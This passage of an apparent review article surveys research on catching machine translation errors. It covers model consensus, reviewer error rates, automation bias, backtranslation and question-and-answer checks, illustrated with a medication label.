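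| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The committees did better than the best of three single results in 10 of the 18 comparisons, worse in three and the same in five. Using the best of three is slightly unfair to the committees, which never did worse than the most elaborate prompt alone. Most of the differences were tiny. The only large gains were for the two GPT-OSS models, whose single results varied a lot with the prompt.

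Chopra and colleagues conclude that committees, in which three answers from the same model are put to a vote, make the results much more stable. That seems fair for the GPT-OSS models, but the three answers share all of the model's gaps in knowledge, so voting could only remove random errors. Training on about 170,000 labelled examples helped far more, raising GPT-4o mini's score from 0.54 to 0.92 on WMT22 and from 0.39 to 0.51 on WMT21. A committee of three different models would be a better test of whether agreement helps.

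### Products that sell agreement

Some companies sell agreement between models as a form of checking. MachineTranslation.com, a service of the translation company Tomedes, sends a text to many AI systems and gives the user the translation that most of them agree on. The company says on its own page, *What MachineTranslation.com is and why it exists*, that cross-checking a text with "22 independent systems" cuts the risk of error by 90% compared with a single model.

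There is only weak evidence that agreement between models shows a translation is right. MultiLingual's *MachineTranslation.com Expands Its AI Consensus Pool*, an announcement in a trade magazine, reports a reduction in critical errors of "up to 90%" based on internal benchmarking, but gives no sample size or method. An earlier announcement in the same magazine, *MachineTranslation.com Expands to 22 AIs, Setting a New Standard for Translation Accuracy*, reports 18–22% fewer errors and stylistic mismatches, also from internal evaluations. The two figures may measure different things, but the smaller one is much easier to believe.

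The claim that the systems are independent is also doubtful. The 22 include both Google's translator and Google's Gemini. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, the 22 would be equivalent to about four independent systems, and at 0.56, to fewer than two. Nobody has published the actual correlation for this group. The service probably still filters out mistakes that only one or two systems make, which is useful, and users can see each system's translation as well as the winning one.

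Choosing the winner separately for each sentence, as the earlier announcement describes, can also mix wording from several models in one text. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), which combines several LLMs to translate counselling conversations, warns that terminology and tone can become inconsistent when a dialogue is pieced together from different models. A leaflet might call the same pill *tableta* in one sentence and *comprimido* in the next, and a patient could wonder whether these are two medicines.

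### Disagreement as a warning sign

Comparing models can also show a reviewer which translations to check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this on Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok models each translated 15,493 passages into English. For each translation, Metzger measured how far its embedding was from the average of the other two embeddings. Three stronger LLMs then labelled the errors in a sample of 3,000 translations, using a published human translation for help. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of these himself.

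The LLMs marked about 2.9% of all the translations as having a major error. The table shows what a reviewer would find by reading the 20% of translations that each warning sign ranks as riskiest. "Unusual source text" means text with rare words and few of the stock phrases common in the Pali scriptures.

| How to choose the 20% | Share of all major errors found | Share of chosen translations with a major error |
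|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 2.9% |
| Most different from the other translations | 40.9% | 6.0% |
| Most unusual source text | 48.7% | 7.1% |
| Both signs combined | 60.6% | 8.9% |

Choosing translations by model disagreement doubled the number of major errors a reviewer would find for the same amount of reading. Disagreement was still a crude signal, since 94% of the chosen translations had no major error. Many Pali terms have several defensible English translations, so models can differ without any of them being wrong. The difficulty of the source text, which a program can measure before anyone translates it, was a slightly better signal.

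In the same figures, agreement was only weak evidence that a translation was right. The 80% of translations that were closer to the others still contained 59% of the major errors. Their error rate works out at about 2.2%, compared with 2.9% for all the translations. A reviewer who skipped them because the models mostly agreed would have missed most of the major errors. A stricter standard of agreement might have done better, but fewer translations would have met it.

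Asking stronger models to score the translations worked much better than comparing the translations with one another. Metzger measured this with the AUC, the probability that a translation with a major error gets a worse score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The average score from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.97. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores had an AUC of only 0.81, and a wide gap was an especially weak sign of a major error if none of the scores was low. When the judges were about as strong as the translating models, the AUC of their average score fell to 0.89.

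However, the three strong judges were also the models that had labelled the errors. If they all misread a passage when scoring it, they could misread it the same way when labelling it, and their wrong score would be counted as correct. The strong judges were still useful when tested against Metzger's own labels, but their AUC dropped to 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the weaker judges. The 500 translations he labelled were deliberately chosen to be difficult, which may explain some of the drop.

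Pali is an extreme case. Models disagree less often on a Spanish label, but the same logic applies. If a pharmacist who doesn't speak Spanish runs the label through three programs and one prints *once* where the others print *una vez*, the difference is worth a call to someone who does. It might be harmless, like the difference between *tableta* and *comprimido*, but the call would take only a few minutes. If all three programs print the same sentence, the label is more likely to be right than if the pharmacist had used only one. But they may all have made the same mistake, so for a dose that could kill someone, the pharmacist should call anyway.

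## Experiments on how many errors professional reviewers catch

A bilingual reviewer may miss errors in a translation. To measure how often, researchers give reviewers translations that contain errors and count how many they fix. The results vary a lot, but reviewers often leave between a quarter and a half of the errors in the text, and sometimes more.

### Thirteen planted errors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, chosen so that translators wouldn't need specialist knowledge. The open translation model NLLB translated them, and the researchers then planted 13 critical errors, the same ones in both languages.

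Six of the professionals corrected the texts in advance, to show which words people tended to change. Another 24 did the main editing task, and the last 12 marked the remaining errors. The 24 editors were split into four equal groups, each with three people per language. One group saw plain text. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of the three professionals who had corrected the text in advance had changed, the third on words that xCOMET predicted were wrong, and the fourth on words for which NLLB's uncertainty was high during translation.

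The table shows how many of the six editors in each condition fixed each of seven planted errors, and the overall fix rate for all 13.

| Planted error | No highlights | Highlights from human edits | Highlights from xCOMET | Highlights from NLLB's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Title translated literally | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong number | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
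| Lost negation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong acronym | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **All 13 errors** | **44%** | **63%** | **60%** | **60%** |

Without highlights, professional translators fixed fewer than half of the critical errors. One especially worrying error was a lost negation. The source reported no significant differences between patients' diagnoses, but the altered translation reported significant differences. Only 10 of the 24 editors corrected it, although any of them could have found it by comparing the two sentences.

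The 44% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Four of the 13 were wrong acronyms, and all six editors without highlights missed the same three. They fixed 61% of the other nine errors. Acronyms are easy to skip because they look as if they don't need translating, as "once" did on the pharmacy label.

### Do highlights help?

Sarti and colleagues report that editors with highlights corrected 60–63% of the critical errors, compared with 44% for editors without them. They describe this gain as 16–20%, meaning percentage points. The relative increase is about 40%.

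Most of the translators nevertheless said that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some found them distracting because so many marked text that was fine. Their opinion isn't strong evidence against the highlights, because people can't easily tell what they would have missed. The evidence that the highlights help isn't strong either, because with only six editors in each condition, one unusually careful person makes a visible difference. Editors with highlights from xCOMET or from human edits also did better on an acronym that their highlights hadn't marked in either language, so the highlights can't explain the whole gain.

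Results for ordinary errors were less encouraging. In a sample of the texts, the unedited translations had 94 major errors across the two languages. After editing, an average of 43 remained when editors had no highlights, 38 when they had highlights from human edits, and 58 to 60 when they had either of the two automatic kinds. The ranking of these conditions was very different in Italian and Dutch, so much of the variation is probably noise, but there is no sign that automatic highlights help with errors in general.

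Editors also don't always fix the errors that are highlighted for them. The highlights based on NLLB's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but editors still left 40% of them uncorrected. They changed only 20–25% of the highlighted text, so they had probably learned that most highlights were false alarms. Better highlighting would reduce that problem, but even with highlights based on human edits, editors left more than a third of the critical errors in place.

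Highlights didn't make the editors consistently faster. Italian editors with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch editors with highlights changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may partly explain the difference, but with three people per group, it could also be chance.

### What subject knowledge adds

Some errors are hard to see without knowing the subject. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French machine translations of English abstracts about natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. One group was 16 researchers in the field. The other, which the paper calls "Translators", was four people with a background in translation or linguistics. The translations came from DeepL, Systran and eTranslation,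 the European Commission's system.

Both groups edited the same 24 machine-translated texts. The percentages in the table follow from the paper's counts.

| | Translator group | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages in the machine translations | 358 | 353 |
| Fixed | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
| Left untouched | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |
| **Still wrong after editing** | **164 (46%)** | **98 (28%)** |
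| New errors in passages that had been correct | 26 | 33 |

The translator group left 46% of the faulty passages wrong, and the experts left 28%. Most of the difference came from passages that the translator group didn't edit, which suggests that they either missed the errors or didn't think them worth fixing. Translators often learn to make only necessary changes when post-editing, and some of the errors were trivial.

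Both groups also introduced about one new error for every seven or eight they fixed. Including these new errors, the translator group's texts ended up with 190 errors and the experts' with 131.

These figures are weak evidence about translators in general. The translator group had only four members, and some were students or professors rather than practising translators. The experts were encouraged to edit their own papers, so many of them knew exactly what the source meant. The translator group also edited far more texts over the whole project, 242 in total or about 60 each, while the experts averaged six, so boredom may explain some of the errors the group left untouched.

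Editing still improved the translations substantially. On a scale where 100 means no errors, the machine translations averaged 62, the translator group's edited versions 78 and the experts' 87. The improvement barely showed in the automatic metric COMET, which rose by less than one point for either group.

### Older studies of revision

Before machine translation was good enough to need careful checking, researchers studied how people revise each other's translations. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, gave nine people 40 minutes to revise a Danish translation of a Spanish advertisement with 45 errors in 514 words. The revisers had recently graduated in translation or were about to. They noticed 51% of the errors and changed 47%, though not every change was an improvement. The best reviser noticed 80% of the errors, and the worst two noticed 38%.

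The revisers noticed 85% of the grammatical errors but only half of the accuracy errors, such as a changed meaning, and a third of the factual errors. Current models rarely make grammatical errors, so an overall detection rate from a text with many of them would overstate the share of errors a reviewer would find in fluent output.

Brian Mossop's review *Empirical studies of revision* describes an experiment on older machine translation in which revisers corrected almost 80% of the errors, more than in most of the other studies. But the errors that remained were typically those that would seriously mislead a reader.

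Reviewers may also catch more errors when they compare the translation with the source. In another experiment that Mossop describes, 14 professionals revised translations twice, once while comparing them with the source and once by reading mainly the translation. In the English-to-French results, they missed 890 necessary corrections when reading mainly the translation and 727 when comparing, about 18% fewer. However, they also introduced more errors of their own when comparing, 113 against 89.

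Ipsen and Dam found that reading order might also matter. The five revisers who looked at the translation before the source caught 49–80% of the errors, while the four who started with the source caught 38–47%. One possible reason is that someone who has just read the source already knows what the translation should say, and may read that meaning into it. But there were only nine revisers and they chose their own methods, so the difference may not be due to reading order.

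### What a second reviewer adds

An obvious remedy is to have two people check the text. If each misses half the errors, more than a quarter will probably get past both, because some errors are harder to find than others.

Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer still misses 50% overall. Both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy errors and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the hard ones, which averages out at 41%. In general, if *q* is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error, the share that two reviewers both miss is

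mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

A second reviewer adds less when the errors differ more in difficulty, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. This is the same problem as error correlation between models.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the *QE4PE* results. The six editors without highlights worked separately on the same 13 planted errors, so we can count how often any two or three of them missed the same error.

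| Number of reviewers | Errors left if all were equally hard to find | Errors left in the *QE4PE* data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 32% | 39% |
| 3 | 18% | 32% |
| 6 | 3% | 23% |

In a batch of 1,000 sentences with 20 critical errors, one such reviewer would miss about 11. Adding a second would reduce that to eight, rather than the six we would expect if they missed errors independently. Even all six reviewers would leave between four and five, because none of them caught three of the acronyms. The calculation combines results from Italian and Dutch editors and uses only 13 errors, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but it's easy to believe that some errors get past nearly everyone.

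A second review of a text finds many errors that the first one missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine-translated news, and then another professional reviewed the marks. The second person deleted 21–25% of them and added new ones equal to 55–59% of the original number. If the second person's list is taken as correct, the first person found a little under 60% of the errors. Translators who reviewed their own marks also added new ones, equal to 30–41% of the original number, so many of their original misses must have been lapses of attention, which a second reading can fix without a second person.

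There was no answer key, so some of the extra errors marked in the second step may have been matters of taste. But Riley and colleagues found that separate groups of translators agreed with each other more after this step, which suggests that many of them were real errors.

Choosing a different kind of reviewer probably helps more with the errors that everyone misses than adding more of the same kind. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the subject experts left fewer wrong terms, while the translators were more faithful to the source's content. One person from each group would probably have fewer missed errors in common than two from the same group. Telling reviewers what to look for, as verification rules do, should also help. A list of the acronyms in a medical text would cost far less than a third reviewer, and might have helped the editors catch the three errors that all six missed.

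### Trusting the machine, or the previous reviewer

A second reviewer may also check less carefully because someone has already checked the text. Riley and colleagues tested a related risk by adding false error marks, each labelled as major, to one document per language pair. They expected reviewers to reject nearly all of them. On average, reviewers kept 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese into English and 25% for English into German. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one reviewer kept 79%.

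Most of these professionals were therefore fairly sceptical, but a few accepted almost anything. A company that hires one reviewer doesn't know which kind it has. It could find out by planting a few errors, which it would then need to remove after the review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite signs that it's wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. Both conditions are common in post-editing. Accepting a sentence takes one click, while correcting it may require research, and a translator who has just seen 200 good sentences has good reason to view the AI favorably.

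Professionals may be less prone to automation bias, or over-trust in a machine's output, than the average participant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Professional translators checking translations are also experts doing familiar work, but they still missed more than half the planted errors in the *QE4PE* experiment. Over-trust may not be the main reason, because people overlooked about as many errors in the Danish advertisement, which they had no reason to think a machine had translated.

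Time pressure is another plausible cause, but the evidence is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text, but their translators chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show how being rushed affects editing. Some of Ipsen and Dam's revisers said they had noticed an error but left it because fixing it would take too long. Screen recordings confirmed few such cases, so the revisers hadn't noticed most of the errors they left.

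In *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 30 licensed English–Chinese translators work with AI assistants that each handled one aspect of quality, such as accuracy or terminology. The translators finished 33.8% faster than with an ordinary GPT-5.3 chat window, and their translations got better BLEU and COMET scores. But we can't tell from these scores whether the translators caught more or fewer of the serious errors.

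Repeating the *QE4PE* experiment with translations from a current model would be much more informative. Such a model makes fewer errors than NLLB, so fewer would reach the reader even if reviewers caught the same share. But the errors would be rarer and read more smoothly, so reviewers might well catch a smaller share of them.

### Human translations contain errors too

Having a person translate the text from scratch does not avoid the problem of reviewers who miss half the errors, because that person will also make errors and somebody will have to check the translation.

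Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tested this at an insurance company. They mixed translations of German business documents by the company's usual freelancers with output from a machine translation system trained on the company's own texts. Ten in-house translators then corrected the English, French or Italian versions. The researchers told them that a machine had translated everything, so that they would judge both kinds of text equally strictly.

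The in-house translators changed 24% of the human segments and 28% of the machine ones. They reported something missing in 3% of each. Wrong terms were somewhat more common in the machine segments (8–16%, depending on the language) than in the human ones (5–11%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the three languages. One translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had written.

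The reviewers had 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds per segment, and three of the ten ran out of time. They very likely missed errors of both kinds. Mixing two translations of the same document may also have created inconsistencies that neither had on its own. The study can't show that the two translations were equally good, but experienced reviewers did find plenty to correct in professional work.

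Correcting a machine translation can even give a better result than translating from scratch. In *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, Killman and Rodríguez-Castro had 26 translators correct machine translations of some legal texts and translate others from scratch, all from English into Spanish. The corrected machine translations scored significantly higher under a professional association's marking criteria. A law firm that banned machine translation to avoid its errors could therefore end up with more errors, and it would still need a reviewer.

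## Experiments with people who cannot read the translation

Most people who use machine translation have no bilingual reviewer. A pharmacist who can't read a Spanish label can hand it over anyway, reword the English and translate it again, or look for someone who knows Spanish. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a translation when it is good enough and rejecting it otherwise.

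Without help, people are bad at judging translations they cannot read. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse situation, in which people can read the translation but not the source. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors saw Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Half the translations contained errors. One turned "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" into "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to the wrong picture.

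The 63 visitors with no Spanish gave no sign of noticing any type of error, even when the English was clumsy, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Visitors who lost points because of a misleading translation were more likely to start comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who weren't proficient in Spanish. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people often relied on the translations because they had no way to judge them, rather than out of trust.

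### How backtranslation works

The usual remedy is backtranslation, which is free and takes seconds. A program translates the Spanish back into English, and the pharmacist compares the two English texts.

Some errors are easy to catch this way. *Lost in Translation* (2024), an article on a medication-safety website, describes an injection pen prescribed for use once daily. The pharmacy's computer printed *Inyectar 3 veces al dia*, and the pharmacy dispensed the medicine several times before anyone noticed. Almost any translation program would have translated that back as "Inject 3 times a day".

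But the second translation can also go wrong. The table shows four possible results for the pharmacy label.

| Spanish label | Backtranslation | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tome una tableta una vez al día (correct) | Take one tablet once a day | A match, rightly |
| Tome una tableta una vez al día (correct) | Drink one tablet once a day | A problem that isn't there |
| Tome una tableta once al día (wrong) | Take one tablet eleven a day | A real problem |
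| Tome una tableta once al día (wrong) | Take one tablet once a day | A match, wrongly |

In the second row the return pass adds an error, because *tomar* can mean "take" or "drink", but the pharmacist only has to make a phone call to resolve it. In the last row the return pass repairs the error. The program might copy "once" unchanged, or it might correct "eleven a day" to "once a day" because nobody takes a tablet eleven times a day. The pharmacist then has two identical English sentences and a label that prescribes eleven doses. This is worse than having no check, because the match reassures the pharmacist.

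### How a return pass can hide more errors

A back-translation model that gets better at producing the expected English may also get worse at revealing errors. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested this on manuals for farm machinery, with 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages. The errors included changing a number, removing a "not", and weakening "must" to "should". A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the faulty sentences back into English, and a program checked whether each error was still visible.

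Before Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its backtranslations showed 87% of the errors (leaving out a group in which a whole condition was missing). After the training, they showed 67%, and the share for weakened obligations fell from 94% to 30%. The model's COMET score on the unmodified text rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a company that chose its back-translator by quality score would have chosen the version that showed fewer errors.

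The model had apparently learned what these manuals usually say. After training, about 21% of its backtranslations of unmodified text were word-for-word copies of the English original, up from 1% before. This happened even though its instructions were to translate exactly and not to correct anything.

Larger general models haven't had this special training, so the figures don't apply to them directly. But they can also predict what a medicine label usually says, so they could make the same kind of repair. Doing the backtranslation in a new chat is a sensible precaution, because a chatbot can easily reproduce the English original if it is already in the chat.

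Oksanen also trained the same small model to read both texts and report differences. After training, it caught 90% of the same errors, up from 22%. However, when Oksanen checked a sample of its alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false.

Backtranslation may also add little to other automatic checks. Metzger had a program translate English versions of Pali passages back into Pali and compare the wording with the original. On a set of 3,000 translations with extra errors, a reviewer who read the 20% with the worst match would find 67.1% of the major errors. Using the two warning signs described earlier, unusual source text and disagreement between models, the reviewer would find 71.0%. Adding backtranslation to those two signs raised this only to 72.5%.

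### More confidence, but no better translations

People might still use backtranslations well, because they know what they meant to say. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested this with 52 English speakers. Participants looked at screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel booking page with a special request, and wrote the request in their own words. A program translated it into Czech or Estonian as they typed. They could reword the English as often as they liked before submitting the translation and rating their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

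The researchers randomly switched three aids on and off: backtranslation, highlights on words that a quality estimation (QE) program flagged as likely causes of errors, and suggested paraphrases. They collected 2,486 completed tasks, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the translations from 1 to 5.

Backtranslation raised confidence by about 0.6 points. The average quality rating was 4.19 to 4.26 with backtranslation, depending on which other aids were on, and 4.12 to 4.17 without it. The difference in quality ratings was not statistically significant.

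Rewording sometimes helped. One participant's sentence "I teach my son English" was translated into Czech as teaching the son an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. But when another participant changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", the Czech got worse. In about 69% of the tasks, no complete earlier version of the message was recorded, so most people probably submitted their first attempt. The translations were also already fairly good, which left little room for improvement.

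Participants felt more confident with backtranslation, which isn't necessarily bad if the translations are good. Average quality was 4.19 while average confidence was only 3.59, so some participants may have been too cautious. But across the experiment, the correlation between a participant's confidence and the quality of the translation was only 0.14, so confidence was a very weak guide to which translations were good.

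### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied a much more serious decision than whether to send a hotel request. They asked 65 physicians who could not read Chinese to judge Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

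All 65 physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them, chosen at random, judged the sentences again with a backtranslation, and the other 30 did so with a QE label. The label rated the translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and found that nine carried a moderate, high or life-threatening clinical risk.

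Mehandru and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

CWA = (1 / S) × Σ (± cₛ / 5),

where S is the number of sentences and cₛ is the confidence in the decision on sentence s. The sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A right decision at full confidence adds 1, a wrong one at full confidence subtracts 1, and a wrong one at the lowest confidence subtracts only 0.2. The measure therefore rewards people for knowing when they are unsure.

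The QE group's average score rose from 11.2% without help to 19.6% with it. The backtranslation group's went from 7.9% to 8.6%, which could easily be chance. These are all low scores. A physician who confidently handed over every translation would have scored 7.1% ((15 − 13) / 28).

Backtranslation did much better on the dangerous sentences. The table shows the share of physicians who rightly withheld each of six of the nine riskiest translations. The paper gives no figures for the other three.

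| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With QE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

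The QE labels were partly to blame. The program gave only two of the nine risky translations its lowest label. It labeled two others as consistent with the source and the remaining five, including both high-risk ones, as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who trusted the labels would have had little reason to withhold those translations.

The physicians in the backtranslation group did worse than the QE group on the adequate translations, so they were probably more suspicious of every translation, and someone who withheld all 28 sentences would have caught every error. However, CWA gives the same weight to withholding a good sentence as to handing over a dangerous one. In an emergency department, withholding a good sentence may mean waiting for an interpreter, while handing over a dangerous one may kill someone. Backtranslation was therefore arguably the better aid in that setting,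 despite its lower overall score.

### How the question-and-answer method works

With backtranslation, readers must find the differences between two texts themselves. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a method that points to them. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second program removes any that contradict the sentence. A model then writes questions about the sentence and answers each one twice, once from the source and once from a backtranslation. Answers that differ suggest an error.

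Suppose the label says "Take one tablet once a day" and the translation is *Tome una tableta dos veces al día*. The reader might see this table:

| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each time? | One | One |
| How often should you take them? | Once a day | Twice a day |

A program can also turn the answers into a score:

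AskQE = (1 / N) × Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two answers to question i, and D is their similarity from 0 to 1. If D is the share of words the answers have in common, the first pair scores 1 and the second 0.67, for an average of 0.83. That sounds fairly good for a label that doubles the dose. The table is much more useful than the score, because any pharmacist can see what is wrong.

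The method can miss an error if none of the questions cover it, or if the backtranslation repairs it before the model answers. For example, if *once al día* comes back as "once a day", all the answers match. Ki and colleagues assumed that a good translation system was unlikely to hide errors like this. Oksanen's experiment shows that this assumption isn't always safe.

AskQE's scores also separated planted errors by severity more clearly than natural ones. On planted errors in COVID-19 texts, the average score was 0.82 for spelling mistakes and 0.50 for changes of meaning. On natural errors in biomedical translations, it was 0.74 for translations with no real error and 0.69 for those with a critical error. The comparison is rough because the texts were different. Still, a gap of 0.05 makes it hard to choose a threshold.

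### Four aids compared

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested question-and-answer tables and three other aids on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, imagined sending them to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and rated each translation "safe to share as-is" or "needs bilingual review before sharing". Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. Most of the unsafe ones contained a critical error deliberately inserted using GPT-4o.

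Participants judged each translation first without help and then with one randomly assigned aid. The first group saw xCOMET's error highlights on the Spanish text. The second read a short assessment by Llama-3 70B. The third got a backtranslation from Google Translate, and the fourth got a question-and-answer table.

| Aid | Right decisions alone | Right decisions with aid | CWA alone | CWA with aid |
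|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| LLM explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The group with question-and-answer tables had the highest accuracy at both the start and the end. Backtranslation produced a slightly larger gain, 11.3 percentage points compared with 10.6 for the tables, and the final results of the two groups did not differ significantly. With about 18 people per group, there is no good reason to think either of these two aids is better.

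### Evidence or a verdict

Highlights and explanations show users what a program has judged to be wrong, and users can only believe it or not. Backtranslations and question-and-answer tables give users evidence to weigh for themselves, using their ability to read English well and their knowledge of what matters in the message, both of which the program may lack. One participant liked that the table showed when one text said "mild" and the other "severe", a difference whose importance is clear without knowing Spanish.

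The highlights were particularly unhelpful because they marked words the participants couldn't read. Participants also found them the most mentally tiring of the four aids. People who read an explanation changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7–8% for backtranslations and tables. Participants still rated explanations exactly as helpful as those two aids. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, warn that extra information can increase trust simply by being there, even when it suggests that the translation is wrong.

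The physicians' results suggest the opposite, since the QE label was a verdict and improved their overall reliance more than backtranslation did. Perhaps the backtranslations from Chinese were rougher than those from Spanish and made good translations look bad. The value of a verdict also depends on the model that produces it. Llama-3 70B is far behind current models, and a much more accurate explanation might well help users more than a backtranslation, though they would still find it hard to tell when the explanation was wrong.

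Evidence about a translation helps reviewers only if they can use it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people source texts next to their translations. Some translations were easy to read but had lost content, and others were more faithful. For simple stories, participants rated the faithful versions higher, but for complex literary and philosophical prose they showed no reliable preference, even though the source was on the screen. The study measured ratings, not decisions to send a text, but comparing a contract with its backtranslation is probably also much harder than comparing two versions of a label.

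### Why bad translations are harder to recognise

In the experiment with the four aids, people were better at accepting good translations than at rejecting bad ones, partly because they leaned towards accepting. Someone who accepts everything gets every good translation right and every bad one wrong. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad translations is a better measure of how well people told them apart.

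| | Accepted good translations | Accepted bad translations | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24 |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 45.4% | 30 |
| LLM explanation | 70.9% | 31.9% | 39 |
| Backtranslation | 80.5% | 37.8% | 43 |
| Question-and-answer table | 84.8% | 31.3% | 54 |

Even with no aid, people did better than guessing, probably because English and Spanish share many words and a missing phrase can make a translation noticeably short. Chinese would provide far fewer of these clues. With the best aid, people still accepted nearly a third of the bad translations.

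To reject a bad translation, a reader has to notice a difference between the original English and the backtranslation. A reader who overlooks the difference will press "share", just as they would if there were none. If the backtranslation has repaired the error, even a perfectly attentive reader will accept the bad translation.

Half the translations in this experiment were bad, far more than a current model would produce. Suppose people used question-and-answer tables to check 1,000 sentences, 20 of them with a critical error, and did as well as in this experiment. They would send about 14 of the 20 errors for bilingual review, along with about 149 good sentences. About 0.75% of the sentences they accepted would have a critical error, compared with 2% of all the sentences, which is a useful improvement for checkers who know no Spanish.

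### What might change with current models

Nobody seems to have repeated these three experiments with the models of 2026. *Ouvia* (2026), on speech translation, is one of the closest recent studies. Participants mostly rated the translations' usability between 3 and 4 out of 5, and changed their ratings after seeing information about quality. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests a more realistic decision, in which people choose which sentences of a machine-translated passage are worth sending to a professional. Neither study tests whether backtranslation still reveals a dangerous error.

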